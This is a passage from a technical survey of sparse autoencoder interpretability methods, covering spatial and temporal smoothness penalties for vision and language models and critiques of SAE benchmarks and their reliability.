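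The encoder separates the two more directly, by computing a patch's smooth code only from the neighbouring activations, with an attention layer that weights some neighbours more than others. The smooth code can therefore hardly represent an object that appears only in that patch. The encoder then subtracts the smooth reconstruction from the patch's own activation and computes the local code from the remainder. Each code has its own atoms and sparsity limit. The TopK version needs no L1 terms and allows 14 active smooth latents and 2 active local ones.

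### Recovering known concepts

Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic activations with 256 known concepts on a 16 × 16 grid. They made the smooth concept maps by blurring random noise and keeping the higher values. The local maps were small spots that covered only alternate patches. They compared Spatial-SAE with a standard SAE in 60 settings, with five runs each, and counted how often Spatial-SAE did better:

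| | MCC | F1 | Polysemanticity | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 85.7% | 85.0% | 87.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |

These win rates exaggerate the benefit of the penalty. In the synthetic tests, Spatial-SAE received the true smooth and local parts of each activation separately, while the standard SAE received only their sum. No one knows these true parts for a real network. Even without the smoothness penalty, a TopK model that received the two parts separately beat the standard SAE on F1 in 98% of 159 configurations.

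It is fairer to compare that model with and without the penalty. A weak penalty improved MCC in 96% of configurations and F1 in 91%. With a penalty ten times stronger, these figures fell to 64% and 79%. The gain in F1 was at most 6.9 percentage points in the main set of configurations. The penalty therefore helps when the concepts are smooth and its weight is right. The data suited the penalty, though, because the local spots alternate between neighbouring patches, which is just the pattern that the local code's penalty encourages.

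### Results on DINOv2

The real activations come from the last layer of DINOv2, run on images from ADE20K, a dataset in which people have labelled every pixel. Each SAE has 3,072 atoms and about 16 active latents per patch.

For each labelled class, such as "ceiling", Mencattini and colleagues find the latent with the highest F1 over patches and divide its F1 by that of a linear probe trained on the same activations. The normalised F1 is the average of this ratio over the classes that the probe detects well. A score of 100 would mean that single latents do as well as the probe.

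| | Explained variance, standard | Spatial-SAE | Normalised F1, standard | Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.4% | 52.4% | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| BatchTopK | 69.2% | 52.4% | 55.9 | 60.3 |
| ReLU with L1 | 53.7% | 39.1% | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| JumpReLU | 52.2% | 41.4% | 52.1 | 56.7 |

A second score, region coherence, uses the whole code. It takes the average cosine similarity between the codes of two patches in the same labelled region, subtracts the average for two patches the same distance apart but in different regions, and multiplies the result by 100. Matching the distances matters because patches in the same region are usually closer together. For TopK, coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

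The gains carried over to a second labelled image dataset, COCO-Stuff, without further tuning. Normalised F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points there and coherence by 6.5 to 9.0. This is reassuring because the researchers had chosen the penalty weight and the split between smooth and local latents by normalised F1 on ADE20K.

The TopK version explains 18 percentage points less of the variance, which is a large loss of fit, although Mencattini and colleagues call it modest. They also point out that most of the loss is in detail that changes quickly from patch to patch. The standard SAE's advantage in explained variance grows from 0.11 for the slowest changes across the image to 0.37 for the fastest. The fast-changing detail probably includes borders, thin objects and small parts, so the TopK version may be losing concepts as well as noise.

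Spatial-SAE's advantage is smaller when the SAEs are compared at the same fit. A standard TopK SAE with 8 active latents explains 61.1% of the variance and has a normalised F1 of 58.0. Spatial-SAE needs 64 active latents to explain the same share, and its normalised F1 is then 61.0. The advantage shrinks from 8 points to 3, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.3 across runs. Spatial-SAE still does better on labelled classes, but whether to use it depends on how much someone needs accurate reconstruction. It also takes about three to five times as long to train on ADE20K.

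### What the penalty contributes

Spatial-SAE changes the encoder as well as the loss, so the comparison above doesn't isolate the penalty. One ablation does. Mencattini and colleagues used an encoder that computes both codes from the patch's own activation, and changed only the penalty weight μ. These are the median changes over 14 matched pairs of TopK runs:

| Penalty weight μ | Explained variance | Normalised F1 | Region coherence |
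|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.001 | −5.5 | +6.5 | +2.5 |
| From 0.001 to 0.01 | −25.9 | +6.8 | +0.1 |
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | −27.9 | −43.1 | +16.0 |

The first step improved normalised F1 in all 14 pairs with a fairly small loss of fit, which is the strongest evidence that smoothness itself helps. The second step brought a similar gain, but few researchers would accept the resulting loss of fit.

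Another ablation tested whether the local code is necessary, using a simpler SAE that had only one code and penalised squared differences between neighbours throughout. At μ = 0.001, the version with two codes scored 6.1 points higher on normalised F1, with almost the same fit. At μ = 0.01, the difference nearly disappeared. The best simple version reached 66.0 while explaining 41.9% of the variance, and the best version with two codes reached 71.0 while explaining 35.1%. A plain smoothness penalty can therefore provide much of the gain in F1, but it needs a higher weight and reduces the fit more.

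### Are smoother maps better features?

Region coherence is useful only alongside a measure of what the latents respond to, because smoothness alone does not show that a feature is good. In the last step of the first ablation, region coherence rose in every pair while normalised F1 collapsed. When the encoder computed smooth codes with a simple convolution over the neighbouring patches instead of using the patch's own activation, coherence rose by 2.2 points but normalised F1 fell slightly.

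The ratings are also weak evidence. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each latent using the seven images that activated it most strongly, and it scored Spatial-SAE higher for all four designs. One score is the map rating described earlier, which favours filled-in maps. The other measures whether the highlighted regions show the same thing in all seven images. This is closer to a measure of monosemanticity, but a whole staircase is easier to recognise than three scattered patches of a staircase, so smoother maps could raise the score without any change in the latent's meaning. The ratings also cover only the latents that best match a labelled class, and they come from a single training run.

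Some holes in a standard SAE's maps may be correct. If a patch in the middle of a ceiling has an activation with no trace of "ceiling", a ceiling latent should not fire there, and filling the hole makes the description of the network less accurate. The linear probe classifies each patch from that patch's activation alone, and the best latents of the standard TopK SAE reach only 57.5% of its F1. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about the classes that no single latent captures, which suggests that many of the errors come from the SAE. This does not show that any particular hole is an SAE error, because F1 also falls when a latent fires outside its class.

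The synthetic results provide separate evidence. A weak penalty usually improved the MCC, which depends only on the atoms, so cleaner maps alone could not explain the improvement. For concepts that cover large areas, smoothness therefore seems likely to produce better features as well as cleaner maps.

The case is weaker for everything else a vision model might represent. Mencattini and colleagues found that the codes of standard SAEs vary much more from patch to patch than the labelled masks do, and that the fastest variation makes up over four times as large a share of the total in the codes as in the masks. They interpret this as a sign of fragmentation. But people label whole objects and surfaces, and a code that also represented edges, textures and small parts should vary faster than those labels, so part of the extra variation could be correct.

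Some latents may not belong to any particular place in the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports non-localised features in vision models and warns that the most strongly activating images may not explain them. A scattered map would not show that such a feature is bad, and a smoothness penalty might distort it. To test this, researchers would have to change latents and measure the effect on later layers. This was not possible in the DINOv2 experiments, because their activations come from the last layer.

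## Smoothness across the tokens of a text

Some concepts last for many tokens and others for only one. The sentence "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy" has the same topic throughout, but the part of speech keeps changing. A smoothness penalty that treats all latents alike would damage the short-lived ones. Suppose a plant-biology latent is active at strength 1 for 100 tokens, and a plural-noun latent is active at strength 1 on "plants" alone. By the formula in the previous section, a total variation penalty of weight μ lowers the plant-biology latent by μ/100 and the plural-noun latent by μ. With μ = 1, the plant-biology latent keeps 99% of its strength and the plural-noun latent disappears. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make some latents smooth and leave the rest free to change.

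### How long concepts last

Ordinary SAE features already show some persistence. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much an activation's component along an atom rises when the latent fires, and what share of this rise remains some tokens later. In natural documents, the median share was clearly above zero after 512 tokens. In sequences made of sentences from different documents, it fell to about zero much sooner. Decay rates varied widely between latents.

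How long features persist also depends on the layer. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured the average dot product between standardised activations a fixed number of tokens apart. As that distance grew, the average decayed more slowly in the deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B, where SAE features also persisted for longer. Removing the persistent features from the activations lowered these dot products significantly.

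An SAE doesn't need earlier tokens to reconstruct the current token's activation, because that activation already contains information about its context. Luo and colleagues added the previous token's latents to a standard SAE's reconstruction, with a fitted weight for each latent, and the squared error fell by less than 1%. If linking the codes of neighbouring tokens is useful, it is more likely to help by improving the features than by improving the reconstruction.

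### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) divides a dictionary of about 16,000 latents before training into "high-level" latents (the first 20%) and "low-level" latents (the rest). As in a two-level Matryoshka SAE, the high-level latents must reconstruct the activation both on their own and together with the low-level ones. An extra loss makes the high-level codes of adjacent tokens similar. This loss doesn't apply to the low-level latents, so they can represent whatever changes from token to token.

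The extra loss is contrastive, meaning that it compares true neighbours with mismatched ones. A batch contains N pairs of adjacent tokens from different places in the data. Let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between the high-level code of the second token in pair i and that of the first token in pair j. The loss for pair i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ],

averaged over the batch, plus the same expression with the roles of the two tokens reversed.

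The mismatched pairs, called negatives, stop the SAE from minimising the loss by giving every token the same code. In a batch of two pairs, a constant code makes every similarity 1, so the expression equals ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If neighbours have identical codes and unrelated tokens share no latents, it is about 0.31. A penalty on squared differences between neighbours' codes would be zero in both cases, so it would not favour the useful code.

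Negatives may not be necessary in practice, since the reconstruction error also discourages constant codes. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with squared differences on Pythia-160M, the latents did not collapse. The share of latents in use rose by 0.06, but the high-level latents became less smooth, and probes using five latents did worse at identifying the subject of a text (by 0.07) and which text a token came from (by 0.10). The contrastive loss therefore seems to help, although the squared penalty may have been too weak.

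The main probing tests used exam questions. They measured semantics by predicting the question's subject, context by predicting which question a token came from, and syntax by predicting the token's part of speech. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, Temporal SAEs did clearly better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on subject and context, and as well or slightly worse on part of speech. The training loss partly explains the context result, because it rewards codes that distinguish one text from another. The subject result is better evidence, because questions on the same subject are separate texts and training used no subject labels.

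The split between the two groups is incomplete, since the high-level latents contained about as much information about parts of speech as the low-level ones. When the loss compared each token with a random earlier token instead of the previous one, context probing improved by 0.11 but part-of-speech probing fell by 0.10.

Explained variance was 0.94 on Pythia and 0.75 on Gemma, only 0.01 below BatchTopK in both cases. Scores for written explanations matched BatchTopK's on Gemma (0.83) and were slightly lower on Pythia (0.81 against 0.85). Smoothness did not reduce feature absorption, which was 0.24 compared with 0.22 for the Matryoshka SAE.

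Bhalla and colleagues also steered Gemma with 30 features from each SAE. Steering with the Temporal SAE changed the subject of the text while keeping it more coherent. At high strengths, the Matryoshka SAE often made the model repeat tokens. Steering usually activates a latent at every token, which is closer to how a topic latent normally behaves. However, some of the comparison features had narrower descriptions, which text is less likely to match.

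In another application, they compared the average latents on responses that human raters had chosen or rejected for safety. Latents for crime and violence were more active on rejected responses, as expected. Latents for formal language and quotations were also more active on them, which led the researchers to notice that rejected responses were longer, averaging 49 tokens against 38 for chosen ones.

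### The smoothness score

Bhalla and colleagues measure smoothness by each latent's largest jump. For one text, they compute

(1/n) Σⱼ maxₜ ( |zₜⱼ − zₜ₋₁,ⱼ| / ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖ ),

where zₜⱼ is latent j at token t, xₜ is the activation, and the sum covers the n latents that fire at least once in the text. The final score is the average over texts, and lower means smoother. Dividing by the change in the activation avoids penalising a latent for jumping when the activation itself changes sharply.

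The score uses only the largest jump, so it can fail to detect flickering. Suppose the activation moves a distance of 10 at every step. A latent with values 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and one with values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 both score 0.1, although their total variations are 2 and 5. The score also depends on scale, so it improves if an SAE shrinks its latents and lengthens its atoms to compensate.

A good score is therefore weak evidence of interpretability, especially for a method trained for smoothness. A latent that always has the same value gets a perfect 0 but carries no information about the text. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE's high-level latents scored 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding group in a Matryoshka SAE. This shows that the loss made the latents smoother, as intended. Other tests, such as the subject probes, are needed to determine whether those latents represent topics.

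Making one group of latents smoother can also make another less smooth. A second measure compares the power in a latent's fast changes with the power in its slow ones. It fell from 7.94 for the Matryoshka SAE's first group to 3.85 for the Temporal SAE's high-level latents, but rose from 9.17 to 13.96 for the low-level ones. Over the whole dictionary, the two designs were about equal, at 8.09 and 8.33, so the Temporal SAE had mostly separated slow-changing latents from fast-changing ones.

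### A predicted part and a new part

*Priors in Time* criticises the usual objective of standard SAEs for treating the codes of different tokens as independent, and also for assuming that codes are equally sparse throughout a text. A reader accumulates information, so one might expect later activations to contain more concepts.

The paper tests this by taking the activations at one position in many texts, scaling them to unit length and estimating

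1 / Σᵢ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of their average outer product, which sum to 1. If the activations are spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, the result is k. This number rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text.

The result shows that activations become more varied later in a text, but not that each activation contains more concepts. If every text had one active concept at position 500, drawn from 100 equally common ones, the estimate would be 100 although the correct L0 is 1. An increase in L0 is still plausible, and it would be a bigger problem for TopK's fixed budget than for BatchTopK's flexible one.

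*Priors in Time* also finds that the 500 preceding activations can explain up to 80% of the variance of the current one. This figure overstates how well the current activation could be predicted in advance, because it comes from a projection fitted to that activation. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, even 500 random directions would explain 22% of the variance of a random vector.

The proposed method, temporal feature analysis, writes each activation as

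xₜ ≈ (pₜ + nₜ)D,

where pₜ is a predicted code and nₜ a new one. An attention layer computes the predicted code from earlier tokens. The method subtracts the predicted part from the activation and encodes the remainder with TopK or BatchTopK. Only the new code has to be sparse, so slowly changing information can use as many latents as it needs. There is no penalty on differences between tokens. "Predicted" is a slightly misleading name, because the attention layer uses the current activation to decide which earlier tokens matter.

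On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predicted part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained 17% of the variance on its own, while the new part explained 66%. A component that is nearly the same for every token could produce this pattern, since it adds length but explains little of the variance.

The experiments compare these two codes with those of ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs:

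- Stories: in 50 short stories with labelled events, predicted codes were much more similar within an event than between events. Standard codes had low similarity in both cases and tended to group tokens by word.
- Ambiguous sentences: in "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb. The predicted codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while standard codes followed the misleading one.
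- Dialogue: predicted codes separated the user's words from the assistant's and moved smoothly through a conversation.
- Word grids: the researchers placed nine words on a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a random walk over it. The predicted codes recovered the grid's layout. Replacing the last token's representation with that of another word changed the model's predictions as the grid implied for four of the nine words, and no other code achieved this.

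The first three results partly follow from the design. The predicted codes of neighbouring tokens draw on almost the same earlier tokens, so they should be similar whatever they represent. For instance, removing the ambiguity from the ambiguous sentences hardly changed the similarities between their predicted codes, which could also happen if the code varies little from word to word. The grid experiment is more convincing because it changed the model's output, although it failed for most of the words.

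The predicted code is dense, so one can't interpret it latent by latent, as one can an SAE's code. The individual features that *Priors in Time* presents, such as optimism and slang, come from the new code. The method describes a text's organisation well, but it does not yet provide a list of nameable topics.

### A timescale for each feature

Both methods decide in advance which part of the code should change slowly. Luo and colleagues instead let each latent learn how long it lasts. Their encoder produces an ordinary BatchTopK code aₜ, and each latent then updates a running state,

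hₜⱼ = pⱼhₜ₋₁,ⱼ + (1 − pⱼ)aₜⱼ,

where pⱼ is a learned number between 0 and 0.999. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the states. If a latent with pⱼ = 0.9 fires once at strength 1, its state is 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081. With pⱼ = 0.1, it is 0.9, then 0.09, then 0.009.

The loss does not reward smoothness directly. Training raises pⱼ if carrying the latent forward improves later reconstructions and lowers it otherwise. On Pythia-160M, the median pⱼ was about 0.13 and 95% of latents had values below about 0.45, so most features barely persisted beyond the token where they appeared. The distribution was similar for different starting values. On Pythia-12B, the median was higher, at 0.34.

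Luo and colleagues call the lowest half of latents by pⱼ "fast" and the highest 1% "slow". Fast features often respond to particular strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or a command that creates a database table. Slow features include ones for cosmology, weather and climate, and experiences of discrimination. Slow features fire more than fast ones at punctuation and conjunctions, and less at nouns. Written explanations predicted the firing of fast features better than that of slow ones (0.93 against 0.84 on Pythia, and 0.89 against 0.79 on Gemma). These scores used aₜ rather than the states, so they don't test whether the accumulated signal is interpretable.

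Even the slow features keep their state for only a few tokens. The five slow examples on Gemma have pⱼ between 0.77 and 0.92, so half of the state is gone after about three to eight tokens. On Pythia, one slow example has a pⱼ of only 0.37. To follow a topic for hundreds of tokens, such a feature must fire repeatedly.

The slow states have smoothness scores of 0.05 on Pythia and 0.03 on Gemma, where lower is smoother. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this smoothness is partly a result of the construction, in which the update rule multiplies every change by 1 − pⱼ. Before this averaging, the same latents scored 0.21 and 0.26, worse than standard SAEs.

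Their test of subject information is more useful because it includes plain averaging as a baseline. They joined exam questions from different subjects and trained linear probes to identify the subject at each token. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Gemma-2-2B | Explained variance | Probe on 1% of latents | Probe on all latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.52 (random) | 0.79 |
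| BatchTopK, averaged with pⱼ = 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.64 (random) | 0.91 |
| BatchTopK, averaged with learned pⱼ | 0.73 | 0.56 (slowest) | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 0.73 | 0.80 (slowest) | 0.83 |

When the probe can use all latents, averaging an ordinary SAE's codes gives the best probe but ruins the reconstruction. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it puts most of the subject information into a few latents without worsening the reconstruction. This seems to depend on training the encoder together with the timescales, since learning pⱼ afterwards did not have the same effect.

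The states are much less sparse than the codes that update them. On Gemma, about 23 latents fire per token, but about 560 have a non-zero state. Most of these states are small remnants. Keeping only the 20 largest states reduces explained variance to 0.69, compared with 0.72 for BatchTopK under the same limit.

Luo and colleagues also tried to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI agent reads. They trained a probe at the end of the untrusted text and applied it up to 350 tokens later without retraining it. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at first but fell towards chance, while slow features kept more of the signal. This shows that the signal keeps a similar form in the slow features, but the other codes may still contain the information in a different form.

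### Tests by a second team

Luo and colleagues trained their own versions of the two earlier methods. Their tests are independent of the original developers, but the team has a competing design. The table compares their results for Temporal SAEs with the original ones.

| | Explained variance, BatchTopK | Explained variance, Temporal SAE | Smoothness, high-level | Smoothness, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
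| Pythia, original | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pythia, second team | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Gemma, original | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Gemma, second team | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The smoothness scores on Gemma match exactly, but on Pythia the order is reversed, and the latents meant to be smooth change more abruptly. The reason is unclear. The second team weighted the high-level reconstruction by 0.2 and the full reconstruction by 0.8, whereas the original loss weights them equally. However, the same weights did not cause a reversal on Gemma. The high-level latents did separate subjects better than standard SAEs in one text made from four exam subjects. Their codes were more similar within a subject than between subjects by 0.14, compared with almost no difference for BatchTopK and 0.57 for the slow states.

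Temporal feature analysis did worse than in the original study. It explained 62% of the variance on Gemma, compared with 73% for BatchTopK, and its new code had lower explanation scores on both models. The second team trained on half as many tokens and used TopK for the new code. *Priors in Time* reports that with TopK, the new code sometimes dominated during training on Llama models, and that BatchTopK fixed this. The problem was rare on Gemma, so it may not explain the gap. The method's size is a clearer disadvantage, because its attention layer adds about 1.07 billion parameters, while a Persistent SAE adds only 16,384 to a standard SAE.

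## Comparing objectives, and whether the scores can be trusted

Most of the studies described so far compare a new design with a few older ones, and the inventors of the new design usually run the comparison. Benchmarks that train many designs on the same activations rank them more fairly. But these rankings are reliable only if the tests behind them are, and researchers have recently found serious problems with several of the tests.

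### Many designs on the same activations

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They used seven designs, about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0s from 20 to 1,000. These are the results for the widest SAEs on Gemma, where the differences were clearest:

| Test | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Fit at a given L0 | TopK and BatchTopK ahead of Matryoshka | ReLU with L1 |
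| Absorption, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation | Matryoshka | ReLU with L1 |
| Probing with one latent | Matryoshka at L0s of 40–200, but ReLU with L1 overall, at L0s above 200 | |

Anyone choosing by fit would therefore have preferred TopK or BatchTopK to the Matryoshka SAE, which did best on most other tests. Its advantage grew with dictionary size but often disappeared at L0s above 200. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs over a range of L0s, because many scores depend strongly on L0 and a comparison at a single value can mislead.

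The L1 result in probing is surprising, since L1 does badly almost everywhere else. One possible reason is that a denser code contains more latents that fire on a broad concept such as sentiment. These latents may also fire weakly on other inputs, but the probe learns its own threshold, so it can ignore those activations.

### Recovery of known concepts

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on synthetic activations with 16,384 known concepts. About two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies, some are correlated, and a few are much more common than the rest. Each activation contains 34 concepts on average. Each SAE had 4,096 latents and an L0 between 15 and 45.

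The ranking resembled SAEBench's. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1 despite a poor fit, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK were nearly equal. Matching pursuit, which chooses latents one at a time, had the best fit but recovered the concepts poorly. The pattern mostly held when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, frequencies and hierarchy depth. The main exception was that L1 had the highest MCC when concept strengths varied more.

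Matching pursuit also explained more of the variance when the same number of concepts shared fewer dimensions, although its MCC and F1 fell. More overlap between directions gives a flexible encoder more ways to fit an activation with the wrong atoms. This supports Bricken and colleagues' concern that an encoder can be too strong, at least when the dictionary is trained together with it.

No SAE reached an F1 above about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels for the 4,096 most common concepts, averaged 0.974. Labels give the probes an advantage, but their success shows that a linear method can read the concepts from the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the shortfall comes from the SAEs rather than from the hypothesis that concepts are directions. Part of it must come from the SAEs' width, however, because training strongly favours hedging when there is only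 one latent for every four concepts.

Lack of width can't explain the failures in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Its SAEs had 3,200 latents for 3,200 independent concepts in 100 dimensions, and their L0 of 20 matched the data. When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When frequencies varied, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%, although all four explained about the same share of the variance.

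The recovered concepts were mostly common ones. If they were exactly the most common 7–9%, they would account for about 50–60% of all concept occurrences. The SAEs therefore describe a typical activation better than the 7–9% figure suggests, but they would be of little use for finding a rare concept.

This test is also unusually hard. Twenty active concepts of strength 1 in 100 dimensions cause interference with a standard deviation of about 0.45. If an encoder reads each concept along its own direction, dozens of absent concepts will get scores above 1, so the encoder can't reliably pick out the 20 that are present. The directions overlap much more than in SynthSAEBench. A typical concept's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour would be about 0.35 here, compared with 0.15 in that benchmark.

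Matryoshka SAEs lead on SynthSAEBench but fail on the other benchmark, whose concepts are independent. They are designed to learn general concepts first, which helps only when concepts form hierarchies, as they do in SynthSAEBench. A ranking on synthetic data is therefore informative only to the extent that the data resembles a real network's activations, and nobody can check that resemblance directly.

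In Bal's toy model, which has 22 well-represented concepts in eight dimensions, fit and recovery can move in opposite directions. A concept counts as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some atom is at least 0.9.

| | L0 | Squared error | Concepts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, weak penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| ReLU with L1, strong penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
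| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

Bal also found that a well-matched atom can belong to a latent that never fires when the concept is present. This happened for 2 of the 22 concepts in a well-trained SAE and 17 in a poor one. One cause is that the toy network stores some pairs of concepts in opposite directions. If the sign is ignored, a single atom matches both concepts, but its latent can't be negative and so fires for only one of them. The MCC also ignores signs and would miss this problem, which is a reason to report F1 with it.

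### Baselines with random parts

A real network has no known concepts, but one can still ask whether an SAE scores better than something that has learned less. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trains SAEs in which one part stays at, or near, its random starting values:

- Frozen decoder: the atoms are random and fixed, and only the encoder learns.
- Frozen encoder: the directions that the encoder reads are random and fixed, while the thresholds and atoms learn.
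- Soft-frozen decoder: the atoms can learn, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

In the headline comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing on RAVEL. These figures hide large differences between the baselines. The main experiments used 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B:

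| | Explained variance (JumpReLU) | Probing with one latent (BatchTopK) | RAVEL (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | – | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The frozen-decoder baseline matches the trained SAE on probing because the probe uses only the codes, and the baseline's encoder is still trained. Probing therefore provides no evidence about the atoms. Explained variance and RAVEL both use the atoms, and both scores fall clearly when the atoms are random.

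The frozen encoder is a better control for probing. Guessing would score 0.50, so random directions achieve about three quarters of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The probe picks the best of tens of thousands of latents for each concept, and with that many, some random direction will match the concept fairly well by chance. The frozen encoder does do worse than a trained SAE on the interpretability test, where only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

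The near-matches on fit and causal editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, which can still learn a great deal about the activations. An atom that starts perpendicular to a concept can move until its cosine similarity with the concept is 0.6, whereas a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This baseline's success therefore shows that an SAE can score well with atoms that are only roughly right, but it doesn't show that an SAE can do so without learning.

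The researchers describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs. They suggest anyone proposing a new design should show it clearly beats its own frozen versions. This seems a sensible minimum, especially for probing, where a raw accuracy of 0.70 looks more impressive than a margin of 0.05 over random directions.

### Noise and validity

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's tests. To measure noise, he ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the standard deviation of these scores is s, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.9s to be significantly different at the 5% level.

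To check validity, he trained 35 SAEs of five designs on the SynthSAEBench data and built synthetic versions of three of the tests. He then ranked the SAEs by each test and by MCC. A correlation of 1 between a test's ranking and the MCC ranking means they agree completely.

| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 | 0.70 |
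| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 | – |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | – |
| Written explanations | 0.016 | – |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents zeroed | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 latents zeroed | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 500 latents zeroed | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Probing did best overall in the audit, and the version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test. But probing accuracy can saturate. With 16 latents, nearly all the synthetic SAEs detected single concepts with more than 99% accuracy, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

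Chanin advises against any use of spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation. At the usual setting of 10 zeroed latents, targeted probe perturbation had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC. Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect dictionary with perfect codes a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although it looks acceptable at that setting. With 500 latents zeroed, scores on both tests also fell over the course of training for SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

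Scores on a good test of interpretability could also fall during training, because training reduces the loss and, as discussed earlier, a lower loss sometimes requires atoms that mix concepts. The perfect dictionary's low score is therefore stronger evidence against the test than the fall during training.

Given these findings, I was too generous earlier in calling the results on these two tests the most convincing evidence for the regularisers. For example, OrtSAE's advantage of 0.014 over BatchTopK on spurious correlation removal is well within the noise. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is less affected, because they also lead on probing, absorption (which the audit did not cover) and, in SynthSAEBench, recovery of known concepts.

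Small design changes are even harder to evaluate. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested levels, with three seeds each. The differences between versions stood out from the noise on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those measured fit. The other three were RAVEL and the larger probing test with one latent and with five. On several tests, a different version won with each seed. Rankings from different tests had an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that differed more.

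RAVEL gives very repeatable scores, but that doesn't make it a valid test. It needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check it against known concepts. The soft-frozen baseline's high RAVEL score is a reason for caution.

### A test of the tests

Mencattini and colleagues propose a way to check interpretability scores without known concepts, based on their theorem about rate, distortion and polysemanticity. If an SAE may use more active latents or make larger errors, the lowest achievable polysemanticity can only fall or stay the same. They argue that a valid measure of polysemanticity should show the same pattern, and they check this in two ways:

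- Pairs: find every pair in which one SAE has an L0 and an error no higher than the other's, and at least one of them lower. The measure should not rate this SAE as less polysemantic. V is the share of pairs in which it does.
- Overall trend: add each SAE's rank on L0 to its rank on error. The measure should tend to fall as this sum rises. ρ is the rank correlation between the two with its sign reversed, so 1 is ideal.

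Suppose one SAE has an L0 of 40 and an error of 0.20, and another has an L0 of 60 and an error of 0.25. A measure that rates the first as less polysemantic adds to V. An ideal measure has a V of 0, and random scores have a V of about 0.5.

Mencattini and colleagues applied both checks to public SAEBench results. These are some of the scores for TopK SAEs on Gemma:

| Test | V | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 0.89 | −0.68 |
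| Unlearning (removing knowledge of biology) | 0.76 | −0.54 |
| Feature splitting | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The absorption and targeted probe perturbation tests were close to random. For ReLU SAEs, every test except feature splitting moved in the wrong direction. The test based on written explanations takes the most resources to run and did worst.

A likely reason is that the explanation test rarely includes the cases a latent misses. Suppose 1% of excerpts mention dogs, a fifth of those mention poodles, and a dog latent has stopped firing on poodles. The explanation "dogs" fits every excerpt on which the latent fires. Of 50 random excerpts on which it doesn't fire, an average of only about 0.1 mention a poodle. Absorption therefore has almost no effect on the score, even though it makes the code sparser. This would also explain why Jin and colleagues found nearly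 identical explanation scores for SAEs with very different absorption rates.

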